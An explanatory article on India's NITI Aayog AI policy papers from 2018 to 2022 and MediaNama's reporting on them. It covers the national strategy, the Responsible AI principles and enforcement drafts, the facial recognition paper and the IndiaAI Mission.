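# MediaNama's coverage of NITI Aayog's AI strategy and Responsible AI papers

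## NITI Aayog, MediaNama and the sequence of papers

NITI Aayog (National Institution for Transforming India) is the Indian government's policy think tank, chaired by the Prime Minister. Between 2018 and 2022 it published a national strategy for artificial intelligence, two papers on the responsible use of AI and a discussion paper on facial recognition technology (FRT), software that verifies or identifies a person from an image of the face. MediaNama, an Indian publication on technology policy, reported on some of this work and on criticism of it.

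### An adviser without regulatory powers

The government set up NITI Aayog by Cabinet resolution on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which had worked from the top down. It advises the central government and the states on development, and its brief includes involving the states in economic policy-making. It can write papers, convene people and run trial projects, but it cannot make rules, issue licences or impose fines, so it relies on bodies with legal powers to act on its work.

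NITI Aayog's work on AI began with the Finance Minister's budget speech for 2018–19. The speech gave it the task of establishing a national programme on AI to guide research and development, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies. The think tank responded with exploratory pilot projects and a strategy. Its mandate did not include supervising companies or government departments that use AI.

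The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy in India. Unlike NITI Aayog, it can draft bills for Parliament and issue binding rules under statutes such as the Information Technology Act of 2000. It does not always use these powers. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which it released in November 2025, are non-binding, like NITI Aayog's papers. But MeitY could follow a guideline with a binding rule, while a NITI Aayog proposal binds no one until a ministry, a regulator or Parliament adopts it.

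NITI Aayog accepted this division of labour in its own drafts. Its November 2020 slides, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, proposed a new oversight body for AI but gave it only an advisory role, on the ground that existing regulatory instruments are best placed to enforce rules. The regulators NITI Aayog had in mind include SEBI, which supervises India's securities markets, and the Drug Controller General. The new body would also assist the relevant ministries with protocols for sharing data across borders, and MeitY is one of the two ministries named.

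The think tank still works this way. In October 2026, its Frontier Tech Hub produced a framework that states can use to evaluate data centre projects, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026). NITI Aayog could ask the states to plan for sustainable growth but could not make them do so.

### MediaNama and how it reports

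Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist who had edited the digital media news site ContentSutra, founded MediaNama on 27 June 2008 and is still its editor. O.P. Jindal Global University's library says MediaNama covers technology policy and business news, including mergers, venture funding, music and gaming. In his CV, Pahwa (2025) emphasises policy, listing AI, payments, e-commerce, telecoms, media, speech and privacy as the main subjects. MediaNama also runs events, which by his count have reached more than 15,000 people.

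Pahwa takes part in Indian technology policy as well as reporting on it. On his website, he lists the 2015 SaveTheInternet.in campaign for net neutrality (the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike), evidence to a parliamentary committee, and consultations with ministries and the telecoms regulator. In 2016 he co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), the digital rights group whose objections to the facial recognition paper MediaNama later reported. He resigned from it in 2018, four years before that report, and MediaNama presents the objections as the IFF's, so the tie is a weak reason to distrust the piece. But the piece does not mention the tie, which a reader would want to know about when judging how much space the IFF received.

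MediaNama covers government papers in several ways. It publishes summaries of what a paper recommends and reports on outside groups' consultation responses. It also publishes interviews, though none on the NITI Aayog papers have been found. In addition, it files Right to Information (RTI) requests, which are formal requests for records held by an Indian public authority.

These forms need to be credited differently, which is difficult in cases such as MediaNama's report on the IFF response. The report opens with the IFF's main complaints and gives the NITI Aayog paper one short paragraph. MediaNama then explains in its own voice that the subject is important because police in different states are increasingly using facial recognition, which raises concerns about surveillance and privacy. The rest covers the IFF's objections, first on policy and then on implementation, and closes with the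 group's recommendations. The report includes no comment from NITI Aayog.

The article attributes most of the objections to the IFF but leaves a few unattributed. One of these is that, without a data protection regime, no mechanism regulates how Digi Yatra collects, processes and stores data. Digi Yatra is the scheme that lets air passengers in India pass airport checkpoints by facial recognition. The wording doesn't make clear whether the unattributed objections are the IFF's or MediaNama's. Since the article reports the IFF's submission, it is sensible to credit the IFF with the arguments and MediaNama only with the passage on why the subject is important.

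MediaNama's RTI requests, by contrast, bring out information that nobody had published. In response to its request about Digi Yatra, the Ministry of Civil Aviation said that a non-profit foundation runs the project and falls outside the Right to Information Act. Other outlets reported this, including The Wire (2023) on 15 March and the trade publication Biometric Update in *India's government says Digi Yatra biometric system not covered under information law*. Both credited MediaNama.

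### The papers in order

Six documents make up the sequence.

| Date | Document | NITI Aayog's label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2018 | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (slogan: #AIforAll) | Discussion paper |
| July 2020 | Towards Responsible #AIforAll | Working document |
| 18 November 2020 | Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll | Working document |
| February 2021 | Responsible AI, Part 1: Principles for Responsible AI | Approach document |
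| August 2021 | Responsible AI, Part 2: Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI | Approach document |
| 2 November 2022 | Responsible AI for All (the facial recognition paper) | Discussion paper |

Despite its title, the first paper, NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, contains proposals rather than government commitments. A reference page of the same name by SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group of lawyers, gives the date of 4 June 2018 and classes the strategy as a discussion paper. That fits the foreword, in which Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, called the text an "essential pre-read". Kant wrote that the paper deliberately avoided specifics such as execution and financial implications, because its recommendations needed wider consultation and consensus first.

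A working document is a still earlier stage. NITI Aayog's July 2020 working document, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), grew out of a December 2019 workshop organised by the World Economic Forum's technology centre in India. World Economic Forum (2020) describes a consultation with AI ethics experts from around the world on 21 July 2020, followed by the document's public release. *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document*, from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, dates the release itself to 21 July. The working document is marked "draft for discussion" and invited comments until 20 August.

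The November document took the same form. SFLC.in's *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* dates it to 18 November 2020 and gives a comment deadline of 15 December. That allowed 27 days for comments, and SFLC.in objected that government policy stipulates 30. The version on NITI Aayog's website has a deadline of 15 January 2021, so the think tank seems to have extended the period by a month.

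Both working documents open with the same notice that their content is for discussion with stakeholders, "does not necessarily reflect the views of NITI Aayog", and is neither exhaustive nor final. Taken literally, this means that a proposal in the 2020 slides, such as the advisory council on ethics and technology, was not yet NITI Aayog's position, and that critics of the slides were responding to a draft.

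An approach document follows that consultation and sets out the approach NITI Aayog arrived at. CeRAI, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, dates Part 1 to February 2021 and Part 2 to August 2021, and says Balaraman Ravindran and a team from the institute contributed to both. NITI Aayog had used a similar label, "approach paper", in January 2020 for *AIRAWAT*, which covered cloud computing infrastructure for AI. An approach document is a more authoritative record of what the think tank favours than a draft, but it has no more legal force.

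NITI Aayog called its November 2020 slides "Part 2 of the series on Responsible AI", with the July slides as Part 1. It also numbered the 2021 approach documents Part 1 and Part 2. A reference to "Part 2" can therefore mean either the November draft on enforcement or the finished paper that came out nine months later, which has a different text.

NITI Aayog returned to the discussion format for its facial recognition paper. The paper came out on 2 November 2022, according to Greater Kashmir's *NITI Aayog seeks clarity from Govt on Digi Yatra data privacy*, and comments were due by 30 November, according to MediaNama. This gave respondents four weeks to comment on a long document with annexes on inaccuracy, constitutional rights and the law of five other jurisdictions.

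NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* also changed its label between versions. The running title is "Discussion Paper" in the earlier version and "White Paper" in a June 2024 version. A month later it had become a "Research Paper", with a disclaimer that places all responsibility for the contents on the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an independent legal think tank in Delhi. The discussion paper's contents list includes an annex entry on the threat that facial recognition poses to "non-participants", which is missing from the 2024 lists. The material may have moved elsewhere in the text, but anyone who cites the paper on the rights of bystanders should check which version they are using.

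The changes of label seem, if anything, to distance the papers from NITI Aayog's own authority. When NITI Aayog publishes a discussion paper, it at least invites readers to argue with it. A research paper for which another organisation bears all responsibility commits NITI Aayog to very little.

### The MediaNama articles

MediaNama's coverage is concentrated at the end of this sequence. Four articles relate to the facial recognition paper or to Digi Yatra, the paper's case study.

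| MediaNama article | Type | Author and date |
|---|---|---|
| "NITI Aayog Recommendations: Make 'Explainable' FRT Systems, Establish PDP Laws" | Summary of the paper, to judge by the title | Author unknown; probably November 2022 |
| "How Can Digi Yatra's Biometrics-Based Boarding System Comply With 'Responsible AI Principles'?" | Piece on the paper's case study, to judge by the title | Author unknown; probably November 2022 |
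| Report on the IFF's response to the paper | Report on a consultation response | Author unknown; after 30 November 2022 |
| Report on the RTI request about Digi Yatra | MediaNama's own RTI request | Author unknown; by 15 March 2023 |

The dates of the first two are inferred. MediaNama lists both titles under "Also Read" at the foot of its report on the IFF response, and neither is likely to have appeared before the paper did. ("PDP" in the first title stands for personal data protection.) If the November date is right, readers who wanted to comment had a summary in time. The report on the IFF response came after the deadline, too late to prompt submissions from readers.

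No MediaNama article on the 2018 strategy, the 2020 working documents or the 2021 approach documents has been found. This is poor evidence that MediaNama ignored them, because the publication was already ten years old when the strategy came out, national AI policy is within its field, and some of its work is for subscribers only. The available criticism of the 2020 drafts therefore comes from groups such as SFLC.in and the Centre for Internet and Society, which published their comments themselves, and should be credited to them.

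The other titles in the "Also Read" list suggest that MediaNama covered the facial recognition paper so closely because it was already reporting on particular police forces and contracts when NITI Aayog published it. All four concern police systems: Tamil Nadu linking its criminal records to outside databases, Bihar planning facial recognition in two cities, the Kolkata and Delhi police refusing an RTI request, and the National Crime Records Bureau testing whether its system can recognise people in masks. The Responsible AI papers of 2021 were about principles and gave reporters no comparable scheme to follow up.

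## The 2018 strategy and what became of it

In the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, NITI Aayog looked for sectors where AI could bring society large benefits that no single company could collect as profit. It expected companies to invest too little in these sectors unless the government took the lead. It gave the example of agriculture, where farmers need several technologies at once and many organisations have to coordinate. It chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and smart mobility and transport. The guiding aim was "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth".

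NITI Aayog wanted to adapt AI invented elsewhere to Indian problems while building up research at home, and did not expect India to lead in the technology at first. Other developing countries could then use whatever worked in India.

### From barriers to remedies

When NITI Aayog compared the sectors, it found the same obstacles in each. In healthcare, for instance, hospital chains had interpreted the policy on electronic records differently, which held up data sharing. Open clinical data was scarce, and no formal rules covered anonymisation. Since the sectors had these problems in common, NITI Aayog mostly proposed shared infrastructure instead of a separate scheme for each sector. Its executive summary names five barriers, which match up roughly with the remedies in later chapters:

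- Too few people can research or apply AI. The remedies are research centres and training.
- Usable data is hard to get. The remedies are a marketplace for data and the release of government datasets.
- Computing is expensive and few organisations know what AI could do for them. The remedies are a shared computing platform and workshops for officials.
- Privacy and security rules are weak. The remedies are a data protection law and rules for particular sectors.
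- Companies, universities and government seldom work together. The remedies are research centres led by industry and, again, the marketplace.

A later chapter lists six barriers. That list separates research from skills, leaves out collaboration and adds an intellectual property regime that gives people little incentive to develop AI.

The most detailed proposal was for two kinds of research centre. India had 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates, by one count based on LinkedIn profiles, and leading researchers told NITI Aayog that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious work. A Centre of Research Excellence (CORE) would do basic research at an existing institution, such as the Indian Institute of Science. An International Centre for Transformational AI (ICTAI) would turn research into products for one of the five sectors. Industry would lead the ICTAIs,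 and a new company with mostly private-sector managers would choose which ones to fund. NITI Aayog proposed the ICTAIs in response to an earlier government report, which had found that university researchers worked in isolation and lacked links to anyone who could use their results.

Both kinds of centre would share a cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT (AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Assimilation Platform), so that each centre wouldn't have to buy its own hardware. NITI Aayog proposed a capacity of 100 "AI petaflops". A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and AI calculations are usually less precise than those in conventional supercomputing. NITI Aayog credited its description of the platform to Nvidia, which sells the chips such a platform needs.

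The National AI Marketplace was meant to reduce a few large firms' control over data. NITI Aayog argued that these firms bought data in informal deals, with no clear prices and no way to check that the people concerned had consented. In a formal market, a diagnostic centre could sell medical scans, with patients' permission, to a start-up that couldn't collect its own. Separate sections would handle data, annotation (people labelling data so that a model can learn from it) and finished models. NITI Aayog wanted private operators to run the marketplace under government rules, with a blockchain to record who had sold what. But it pointed out that a copy of a dataset is worth as much as the original. The blockchain would leave this main difficulty unsolved, because it couldn't stop buyers from passing on copies.

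On skills, NITI Aayog suggested tax breaks for companies that retrain staff, recognised certificates for informal training institutes, and online courses that count towards a degree. It also wanted to promote annotation work, which could employ many people without much training.

In its chapter on ethics and privacy, the strategy supported the data protection law that a committee under Justice Srikrishna was then preparing. For harm caused by AI, it suggested a negligence test in place of strict liability. Developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor a product would have limited liability, and nobody could sue over speculative harm. This would favour developers over the people they harm, who seldom have evidence of how a company tested its product. Ethics Councils at the research centres would define standard practice.

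Despite leaving out execution and an overall budget, NITI Aayog did give cost ranges for the centres. Each CORE would need ₹50–100 crore and each ICTAI ₹200–500 crore over its first five years, with private partners sharing the cost of the ICTAIs. (A crore is ten million, so ₹100 crore is ₹1 billion.)

Seven years later, MediaNama reported little follow-up to the strategy apart from the IndiaAI Mission, the government's funded AI programme.

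### The Centre for Internet and Society's criticism

The Centre for Internet and Society responded on 13 June 2018, nine days after the strategy came out. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) called the strategy a welcome step and described what they thought was missing.

Some of their objections concern the choice of sectors. NITI Aayog left out defence in a year when India was chairing the international expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. It also overlooked how AI could help people with disabilities, although a government task force had made accessibility one of its ten domains a few months earlier. The second omission is harder to excuse, because NITI Aayog said it was looking for the applications with the greatest social impact and called the programme #AIforAll. The critics also wanted manufacturing and services on the list.

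The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) also objected to the description of India as an "ideal test-bed" for AI. India had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, and CIS warned against using Indians as test subjects for technologies with unknown effects. NITI Aayog wanted a privacy law but didn't propose holding back its projects until there was one. On liability, CIS wanted testing and quality standards in place before anyone discussed safe harbours for developers. It also objected to the surveillance systems proposed for smart cities, which would monitor people on the street and on social media.

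Their complaint about data sharing is weaker. They wrote that the relevant section did not mention anonymisation standards or differential privacy, a mathematical method for studying a population without revealing anything about individuals. But NITI Aayog called for anonymisation standards in its marketplace proposal and explained differential privacy in the ethics chapter.

The authors also criticised NITI Aayog for releasing the paper quietly and without inviting public comments. The Ministry of Planning later told Parliament that NITI Aayog had consulted extensively with ministries, academics, practitioners and industry before the release. Both accounts can be true, because NITI Aayog chose whom to consult and people outside that group had no formal way to respond.

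### The request for money and the dispute with MeitY

NITI Aayog's chief executive said a task force would speed up implementation, according to SFLC.in. But MeitY was already working on the same subject. SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018) describes how, in February 2018, a committee of senior civil servants assigned NITI Aayog to write a strategy, while MeitY set up four committees to create a policy framework covering all aspects of AI.

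The overlap became a problem in May 2019, when NITI Aayog circulated a note asking the Cabinet for ₹7,500 crore, as Analytics India Magazine reported. The money would pay for five COREs, 20 ICTAIs and AIRAWAT over three years, according to Swarajya's *NITI Aayog Unveils Rs 7500 Crore Mega Plan*, which cites the Economic Times. At the 2018 strategy's prices, the 25 centres alone would have cost between ₹4,250 crore and ₹10,500 crore, so the request was in line with that paper.

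MeitY opposed NITI Aayog's role and sent the finance ministry's expenditure committee a rival proposal for ₹400 crore, Electronics B2B reported. An unnamed NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", according to Entrackr. The committee sided with NITI Aayog on funding and cleared ₹7,000 crore to be spent by 2024–25. NITI Aayog's proposal still needed the Cabinet's approval.

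The two plans differed more than the quarrel suggests. MeitY wanted a national AI portal and applications in health and education, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission*, while most of NITI Aayog's money was for research centres and computing. MeitY's applications overlapped with the ICTAIs, but it seems the two could have divided the work. Deciding who would be in charge was harder. Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, wrote that a "long-standing tiff" over which of the two would anchor the project had delayed a national AI centre.

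The government then formed a panel to divide up the work. Its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, led the panel, which included NITI Aayog and MeitY. No record of the Cabinet approving NITI Aayog's request has turned up, nor any sign of the five COREs or the 20 ICTAIs.

AIRAWAT got further, starting with an approach paper in January 2020. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, India's existing supercomputers served weather forecasting and scientific research and could not meet the needs of machine learning. A pilot followed with a capacity of 200 petaflops, nominally twice the 2018 figure. Digital India's *POC for AI Research Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination (AIRAWAT)* still describes the platform as a link between all the COREs and ICTAIs, although the "I" in ICTAI now stands for "Indian".

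### The IndiaAI Mission

The Cabinet approved a national AI programme in March 2024 but gave it to MeitY. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. That is more in total than NITI Aayog had requested, but less per year (about ₹2,070 crore against ₹2,500 crore).

Padho Club, a study site for exam candidates, lists the Mission's seven parts as computing, an innovation centre for Indian foundation models, datasets, applications, skills, start-up finance, and safe and trusted AI. The safe and trusted AI part supports technical tools, guidelines and frameworks, according to Nandi's *AI Governance in India* (2025).

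| 2018 proposal | What followed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| COREs for basic research | No sign of the five planned centres; the Mission has an innovation centre for foundation models | No trace found |
| ICTAIs for applied research | No sign of the 20 planned centres; the Mission supports applications in health, agriculture and education | No trace found |
| AIRAWAT | A 200-petaflop pilot, then subsidised access to chips through the Mission | Adopted in another form |
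| National AI Marketplace | AI Kosh, a government platform for datasets and models | Adopted in another form |
| Training and new courses | The Mission's skills programme, with university courses and data labs | Adopted in another form |
| Incubators and a fund for start-ups | The Mission's start-up finance | Adopted in another form |
| Ethics Councils at research centres | The Mission's work on safe and trusted AI, including a Safety Institute | Adopted in another form |
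| Data protection law | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Adopted |
| An international "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory | Nothing | No trace found |

It's hard to tell how much of this NITI Aayog caused. *AI for All*, from the government's National e-Governance Division, says that the strategy "laid the foundation" of India's AI governance. But the Srikrishna committee was working on data protection before the strategy came out, and by 2024 any government planning an AI programme would have thought of computing, data and skills even without the strategy. The case for influence is strongest for AIRAWAT, because the government built a pilot under the name NITI Aayog had used.

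The Mission has also been slow to spend its money. ThePrint reported low spending in its first two years. The finance ministry gave MeitY about 17 per cent less for 2026–27 than it had budgeted the year before. In *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*, Das names the Mission as one of the schemes behind the cut.

### MediaNama's report of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 the finance and IT ministers launched another NITI Aayog report on AI. Aakriti Bansal covered it for MediaNama two days later in *NITI Aayog Bets on AI for 8% Growth* (2025), whose headline continues "Without a National Strategy in Place". No copy has turned up on MediaNama's own site, but an unsigned AI Spectrum India article, *NITI Aayog's new AI report projects $600 billion GDP boost by 2035*, is very probably a copy. It has the same opening paragraph and includes remarks made to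 MediaNama.

The new report projects that AI could add $500–600 billion to India's GDP by 2035. The figure is tied to NITI Aayog's target of 8 per cent annual growth, which would bring GDP to $8.3 trillion in 2035 instead of $6.6 trillion, according to Lokmat Times' *AI can lead to 8% plus economic growth*. Even if the projection is right, AI would close only about a third of that gap.

MediaNama itself raised the concern that the report may reflect industry's priorities because it draws on analysis by the consultancy McKinsey. It was also concerned that the report does not have the Cabinet approval that would make it official policy.

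Ruchi Gupta, executive director of the Future of India Foundation, expanded on both points in comments to MediaNama. She said the 2018 strategy had focused on what AI could do for health, agriculture and education, while the new report, NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), was "very industry-focused", with an expert council dominated by industry. The council's listed members support her description, as they include the chairman of Tata Sons, the chief executive of Mahindra & Mahindra, the head of a business lobby and two McKinsey partners. But industry also helped with the 2018 strategy, for which NITI Aayog thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey and Accenture. The clearer change is in the choice of sectors, with the 2025 report concentrating on manufacturing, finance, pharmaceuticals and cars. That fills the gap on manufacturing that the Centre for Internet and Society had complained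 about, but gives up much of the social focus that the Centre had wanted to extend.

Gupta also thought the report said too little about jobs. NITI Aayog pointed to Singapore's plans for moving workers into new occupations, but she said it would have been more useful to show how such plans could apply in India, which has surplus labour and far more informal employment.

Her main demand was a national AI policy endorsed by the Cabinet, which she called "imperative". She argued that India needed a coherent strategy and the political weight to carry it out. She had also written that unless legislators were involved, AI policy could become opaque and controlled by an elite. Her foundation found that fewer than 1 per cent of parliamentary questions between June 2019 and April 2025 concerned AI.

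Cabinet endorsement would settle which ministry does what, but it would not give Parliament a say, because the Cabinet is part of the executive. The 2019 dispute is good evidence that endorsement is needed, since NITI Aayog had a strategy and the expenditure committee's clearance but still could not get its programme past a rival ministry. The IndiaAI Mission is evidence that endorsement isn't enough, because the Cabinet approved it and it still underspent. On the demand for a parliamentary say, the 1 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often members ask about other technologies.

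The government says it already has a strategy and a programme to carry it out. When a member of Parliament asked about AI strategy in July 2025, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, replied that the Mission was offering 34,381 GPUs (the chips used to train and run AI models) at subsidised rates, funding four start-ups to build Indian foundation models, and expanding AI Kosh with more than 1,000 datasets. He said existing laws on information technology, crime and data protection dealt with the risks. That month, India's representative added the 2018 paper to the OECD catalogue as the national strategy, and the Press Information Bureau, which publishes government announcements, was still presenting it that way in February 2026.

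So MediaNama's headline is right only if a national strategy needs Cabinet approval. Still, Vaishnaw's answer doesn't really address Gupta's argument. A list of chips and datasets shows that the government is spending money on AI, but not how it would choose between growth and the 2018 strategy's social aims when they conflict.

Calls for a broader policy continued after MeitY's governance guidelines of November 2025. In September 2026, the columnist Nitin Desai asked for a framework in Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), this time to keep India from becoming dependent on others for AI.

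## The 2021 principles and the question of who enforces them

The 2018 strategy left ethical standards to councils at research centres, and the centres seem never to have opened. NITI Aayog's second attempt applied to everyone who designs, buys or runs an AI system. After about 15 months of consultation, the agency published seven principles in its *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021). Six months later, *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), known as Part 2, addressed the harder question of how to get the principles followed.

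### Seven principles and their source

NITI Aayog began with the ways AI can go wrong and sorted them into two groups. One group, system considerations, comes from the design or use of a particular system and affects the people who deal with it. NITI Aayog listed seven of these: unreliable behaviour in new settings, decisions nobody can explain, bias, wrongful exclusion from services, unclear accountability, privacy risks and security risks. One example was an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but actually relied on the background.

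Societal considerations come from the spread of AI in general, and NITI Aayog listed only two, job losses and malicious psychological profiling. Its example of profiling was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the data of 562,455 Facebook users in India. No single developer can deal with these problems, so the government would probably have to do so through policy. None of the seven principles covers job losses, for which NITI Aayog proposed further study, retraining and protection for gig workers.

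| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | The system works as intended, someone monitors it throughout its life, and people it harms can get redress and compensation |
| Equality | People in the same relevant circumstances get the same treatment |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Nobody qualified loses an opportunity because of identity, and anyone can afford to challenge an adverse decision |
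| Privacy and security | Training data stays private and secure, with access only for authorised people |
| Transparency | Outsiders can examine records of the design and functioning "to the extent possible" |
| Accountability | Everyone involved answers for their actions, assesses risks and sets up audits |
| Positive human values | The system promotes such values and does not disturb social harmony |

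NITI Aayog grounded the principles in the Indian Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex. The courts have read a right to privacy into Article 21, which protects life and liberty. Article 38 directs the state to reduce inequality, though courts can't enforce it. For transparency and accountability, NITI Aayog relied on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution as a whole.

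It also invoked "constitutional morality", the doctrine that the Constitution's values prevail over the majority's moral views. The paper cited two cases on the criminalisation of gay sex, Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar, and wrongly credited both to the Supreme Court. The Delhi High Court decided Naz Foundation in 2009, and the Supreme Court overturned that ruling before reaching the same conclusion as the High Court in Navtej Johar in 2018. The doctrine fits awkwardly with the seventh principle, because a minority that demands its rights may well disturb social harmony, and constitutional morality is meant to protect that minority.

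The constitutional basis protects some people more than others because fundamental rights mostly bind the state. Someone treated unfairly by a government system can go to court under Article 14 whether or not anyone adopts NITI Aayog's principles, but someone turned down by a private lender's system usually can't. The principles would therefore matter more for private systems, if they had any force.

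### The principles applied to a welfare tool

Suppose a state government uses a model to screen pension applications, the kind of system NITI Aayog had in mind when it discussed wrongful exclusion. Of 100,000 applicants, 90,000 are eligible. The model wrongly rejects 2,000 eligible people and wrongly accepts 500 ineligible ones, so it is 97.5 per cent accurate. But if 1,500 of the people wrongly rejected belong to a community with only 9,000 eligible applicants, the model rejects one in six of that community's eligible applicants, compared with about one in 160 of all other eligible applicants.

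The principles settle some of this. NITI Aayog warned that a highly accurate system can still fail on other measures. Its self-assessment guide, an appendix to Part 1, tells developers to calculate error rates for each group. A department that followed the guide would find the problem. It would also have to keep monitoring the model after launch and offer refused applicants an appeal they could afford.

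The principles don't specify how large a gap between communities is acceptable. The guide suggests that an ethics committee set the fairness goals, so a committee with low standards could approve the model. The principles also don't specify how many wrongful payments the state should accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, which is probably the most important choice in the design.

The equality principle has a similar gap. It requires equal treatment for applicants in the same circumstances "relevant to the decision", but does not define which circumstances are relevant. People who disagree about whether it is relevant that someone lacks a document, or lives in a district with a lot of fraud, can both claim to be following the principle.

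Privacy can also conflict with non-discrimination. To compare error rates by caste, the department needs to know applicants' castes, but under the guide it should use only the data that training requires. Satish and Syal acknowledged that privacy competes with the use of data to make models fairer, and that India lacks reliable proxies for checking fairness. They suggested making data less sensitive before sharing it, but this helps outside researchers more than it helps the department check for caste bias.

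The transparency principle opens the system's design to scrutiny but doesn't entitle a refused applicant to an explanation of their own case. The guide leaves the department to work out with those affected how much explanation is needed. Older law may entitle applicants to more. Satish and Syal cited a 1970s Supreme Court ruling that requires administrative authorities to give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders. They thought that automating judicial and quasi-judicial functions would probably require explainable AI. A court would have to decide whether screening pension claims is such a function.

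Under the accountability principle, the vendor, the department and the official who relied on the model are all responsible for their actions, but the principle doesn't divide the blame among them. NITI Aayog called this the "many hands problem" and advised departments to set out each party's role in the procurement documents. That would help the department in a dispute with its vendor, but it's less clear that it would help the applicant.

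The best safeguard in Part 1 comes from a case study of India's National Health Authority, which uses AI to flag suspicious claims under the public health insurance scheme. When a claim is flagged, the patient still gets care without delay, but the hospital waits for its money until state investigators have finished looking into the claim. The authority also reserved 8 per cent of the marks in its tender for systems that could learn from feedback and reduce false alarms, and tied part of the vendor's pay to the share of flagged cases that turned out to be fraud. A pension scheme could copy the safeguard by paying flagged applicants while an official checks their claims. None of the seven principles explicitly requires this, though it would protect applicants better than most of them.

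### Part 2 and the draft before it

Satish and Syal recommended that the greater a system's potential for harm, the stricter the requirements should be. They took this formula almost word for word from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, whose approach they describe in an appendix. Where a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and compulsory safeguards. Where the risk is low, companies can regulate themselves. Where the risk is unclear, regulators should use sandboxes (supervised trials, often under relaxed rules) and limited deployments to assess it.

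The European Commission had proposed its AI regulation four months earlier, with risk tiers, requirements for high-risk systems and a ban on some uses. Satish and Syal summarised that proposal but left the task of listing high-risk uses for India to a new advisory body, in consultation with the authorities for each sector.

They divided the rest of the work between three groups:

- The government would adapt existing regulations, fund research, make data available, train officials and require responsible practices in the AI it buys.
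- Companies would put a senior person in charge of responsible AI, train their staff and use open tools to check their systems. Internal ethics boards and outside audits were further options.
- Universities and research institutes would teach ethics alongside AI and add people from the humanities and social sciences to their review boards. The government might also require a statement of social impact from researchers it funds.

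The advisory body would be a Council for Ethics and Technology, with experts in computing, law, the social sciences and particular sectors, and representatives of civil society, industry and standards bodies. It would help regulators draft rules, write model procurement documents and try to keep the states' AI policies consistent, but would have no enforcement powers.

The council was already in the November 2020 draft on enforcement. Other parts of the draft changed more.

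| Subject | November 2020 draft | Part 2, August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees for government systems | Accountable for adherence to the principles, with model terms of reference | An expert body for some projects, with no model terms |
| Definition of high risk | Potential for significant harm to individuals | Potential to violate fundamental rights, or a high likelihood of harm |
| High-risk systems run by companies | Compulsory adherence possible, with self-declaration or an independent audit as proof | Compulsory practices possible, with no set form of proof |
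| AI bought by government | Standards may become compulsory | Responsible practices should be compulsory |
| Advisory council | Seven kinds of expert or representative | Adds experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity |

Part 2 is firmer than the draft on government purchases, and its mention of fundamental rights makes the definition of high risk more useful. But the loss of the draft's ethics committees is serious. NITI Aayog had wanted each committee to weigh a system's harms and benefits and recommend whether to approve it. Each would include a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone to represent the system's users. It would have to document every review and ensure that people could challenge decisions cheaply and that the organisation protected whistleblowers.

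For the pension model, that would have meant a named group of people who had looked at the risks and commented on them in writing. Part 2 says only that a department may set up a body of experts, depending on the project. It does not list a representative of users among the members, and it drops the provisions on whistleblowers. Part 1's self-assessment guide still includes ethics committees, but as advice to the developer.

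Satish and Syal wrote that Indian public procurement already suffered from inefficient monitoring and limited accountability, and that more regulatory layers could be counter-productive. That's a reasonable worry about a committee that reviews every chatbot, but a poor reason to drop the committees for high-risk systems, where a few weeks' delay does much less harm than wrongly refusing thousands of people a pension.

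### The objections and NITI Aayog's reasons

There is no known MediaNama coverage, so the detailed objections come from groups that responded to the consultations. Deccan Herald did report on the oversight body proposed in the November draft.

SFLC.in complained that people had too little time to respond to the July 2020 draft. It argued that the consultation needed to be long enough because India was at an early stage in exploring AI and its effects on citizens. SFLC.in's pages give different dates for the consultation. One gives 21 July for the release and 31 July for the first deadline, while *RTI Reply by NITI Aayog on Working Document on Responsible AI* gives 30 July and 10 August. Either way, the public had about ten days at first. NITI Aayog later extended the deadline to 28 August, so it seems to have accepted that the first one was too short.

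SFLC.in also filed an RTI request on 5 August asking which experts NITI Aayog had consulted. The question was fair because the draft mentions an expert consultation on 21 July, by most accounts the day NITI Aayog released it. NITI Aayog traced the consultations to earlier discussions of a national AI ethics framework.

The Centre for Internet and Society was more favourable. It called the July draft a significant statement of intent and approved of its attention to constitutional responsibilities. But it wanted NITI Aayog to set out the next steps in research and policy so that the principles could become an "actionable framework". The November draft made some progress towards this, but Part 2 reversed part of that progress.

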